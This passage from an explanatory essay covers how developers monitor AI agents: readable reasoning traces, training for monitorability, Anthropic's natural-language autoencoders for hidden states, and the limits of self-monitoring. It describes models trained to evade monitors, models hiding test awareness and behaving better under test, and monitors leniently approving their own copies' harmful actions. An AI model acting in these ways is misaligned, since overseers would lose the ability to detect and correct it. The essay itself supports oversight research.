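Researchers disagreed in public about how alarming this was. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote in September that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head" and called this extremely concerning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that confused reporting could set off a race toward models that can't be monitored. Both had signed the 2025 paper that called readable reasoning a fragile opportunity. The OpenAI study that Pachocki co-wrote,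 published two months later, concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

A model monitoring itself can lose access to its own reasons. If it rereads its transcript in a fresh context, it has no more access to unwritten reasoning than an outside reader. It may have some access within the same conversation, through stored internal results, but introspection experiments have found that kind of access unreliable. OpenAI reports that confessions remained effective even when the model had answered without any reasoning trace. This is encouraging, though a model could confess to some violations, such as a wrong word count, just by rereading its answer.

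There are also reasons to expect written reasoning to stay useful for a while. Forty minutes of competition maths is far shorter than the day-long tasks agents now attempt, although the two measures of difficulty aren't directly comparable. An agent working over hundreds of steps still has to write commands, messages and notes, all of which a monitor can read. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that frontier models could generally be monitored through their reasoning traces, though imperfectly.

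Training can also make reasoning traces easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra training stage that rewards high mutual information between a model's reasoning trace and its output, a measure of how much knowing the trace reduces uncertainty about the output. The method needs no labels and no monitor, so it doesn't teach the model to satisfy a particular monitor. It improved monitoring of three models whose traces had become less useful in different ways, for example because training had compressed them or taught the model to evade a monitor. It also made unsafe responses easier to predict in models whose traces had not been degraded.

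A trace can predict an output well and still omit the reason for it. For example, if the accounts agent writes "I will now pay $84,200", the sentence predicts the payment perfectly but doesn't mention any doubt about the invoice.

### Turning hidden states into text

Another approach is to read the hidden states directly. A probe detects one property that researchers chose in advance, while newer tools try to describe in words whatever a hidden state contains. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one of these newer tools, from Anthropic.

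It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a hidden state and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original list of numbers:

hidden state → description → reconstructed hidden state

Reinforcement learning trains the pair to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstructor has to guess it and usually does worse. The method needs no human labels, and nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for.

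Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, which a text monitor would have missed. This matters for safety because a model that recognises a test may behave better than in real use. The researchers supported these findings with other methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned, and agents with the tool did better than those without it.

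Unlike introspection, this method gives the hidden state to the verbalizer as input, so the model that did the work doesn't have to detect or disclose anything. A fluent description can still be wrong, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truth or clarity. The two networks could come to rely on phrasing that helps the reconstructor but misleads a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, which is evidence against complete failure but doesn't guarantee that any one description is right.

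In principle, such a tool can detect a problem early. A description of the hidden state at step 3 could reveal uncertainty about a digit, and the software could then reopen the invoice. This would help only if the network had represented that uncertainty. Producing a description also takes more computation than a probe's single calculation, because a language model has to write each one, so developers would probably have to choose which moments of a long run to examine.

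In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team was concentrating on present-day safety work, including monitoring for misaligned behaviour that models don't put into words. One reason was concern that monitors which read only a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models improve. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect hidden states.

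### How much weight a self-check can bear

The practical case for self-monitoring is strong. The model has already processed the documents and tool output, and its internal results are still in memory, so a follow-up question requires little computation beyond processing the question and generating the reply. The model can answer before its next action, without the whole run being sent to a second system. A second model would need more computation and might miss many of the same problems, since capable models tend to make similar mistakes.

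Khullar and colleagues also found that GPT-5 was very good at recognising its own failing patches in a fresh context. The model could judge its own work, but the format of the question suppressed part of that ability. A model that reviews its own action in a new context can be useful for catching slips.

Asking a follow-up question saves compute because it continues the conversation in which the model acted, but Khullar and colleagues found the bias toward leniency in this same format. Moving the check to a fresh context removes the bias but loses part of the savings. It also doesn't correct errors that come from the model's standards or beliefs.

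Safety researchers worry that a model might deliberately approve the harmful actions of its own copies. Khullar and colleagues observed lenient approval even in models that were very unlikely to be scheming. A developer who has ruled out deliberate collusion may therefore still have a monitor that approves harmful actions, and a monitor's approval of its own bad work does not prove that it has hidden aims.

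An alarm from a self-monitor is much more useful to a developer than the absence of one. Suppose 1% of an agent's payments are wrong or harmful, and the self-monitor flags 2% of the good ones. The table uses invented catch rates to compare the self-monitor's value for two kinds of fault.

| Source of the fault | Catch rate | Chance of a fault after an alarm | Chance of a fault after a pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
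| Mostly slips | 50% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Mostly shared misjudgement | 10% | 4.8% | 0.9% |

An alarm is worth investigating even from the poor monitor in the second row, because a flagged payment is almost five times as likely to be bad as an average one. But a pass lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.9%, so letting it replace another safeguard would be a mistake.

A developer could reasonably allow a self-monitor to pause a run, request a second opinion or reopen a document, since a mistaken pause usually only delays the work. The surrounding software should trigger the check before risky actions, so that it doesn't depend on the agent deciding to ask, and should show the monitor the action in a fresh context with the source documents. The developer should measure the monitor's catch rate on actions the agent itself produced, and measure it again when the model changes.

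Permission for an irreversible action should depend on evidence from outside the model. For the accounts agent, this could be a payment limit enforced by the bank, a match with a purchase order that the agent can't edit, or a person who compares the amount with the invoice. Confessions are more useful after the run, when auditors must choose which of thousands of finished jobs to read first.
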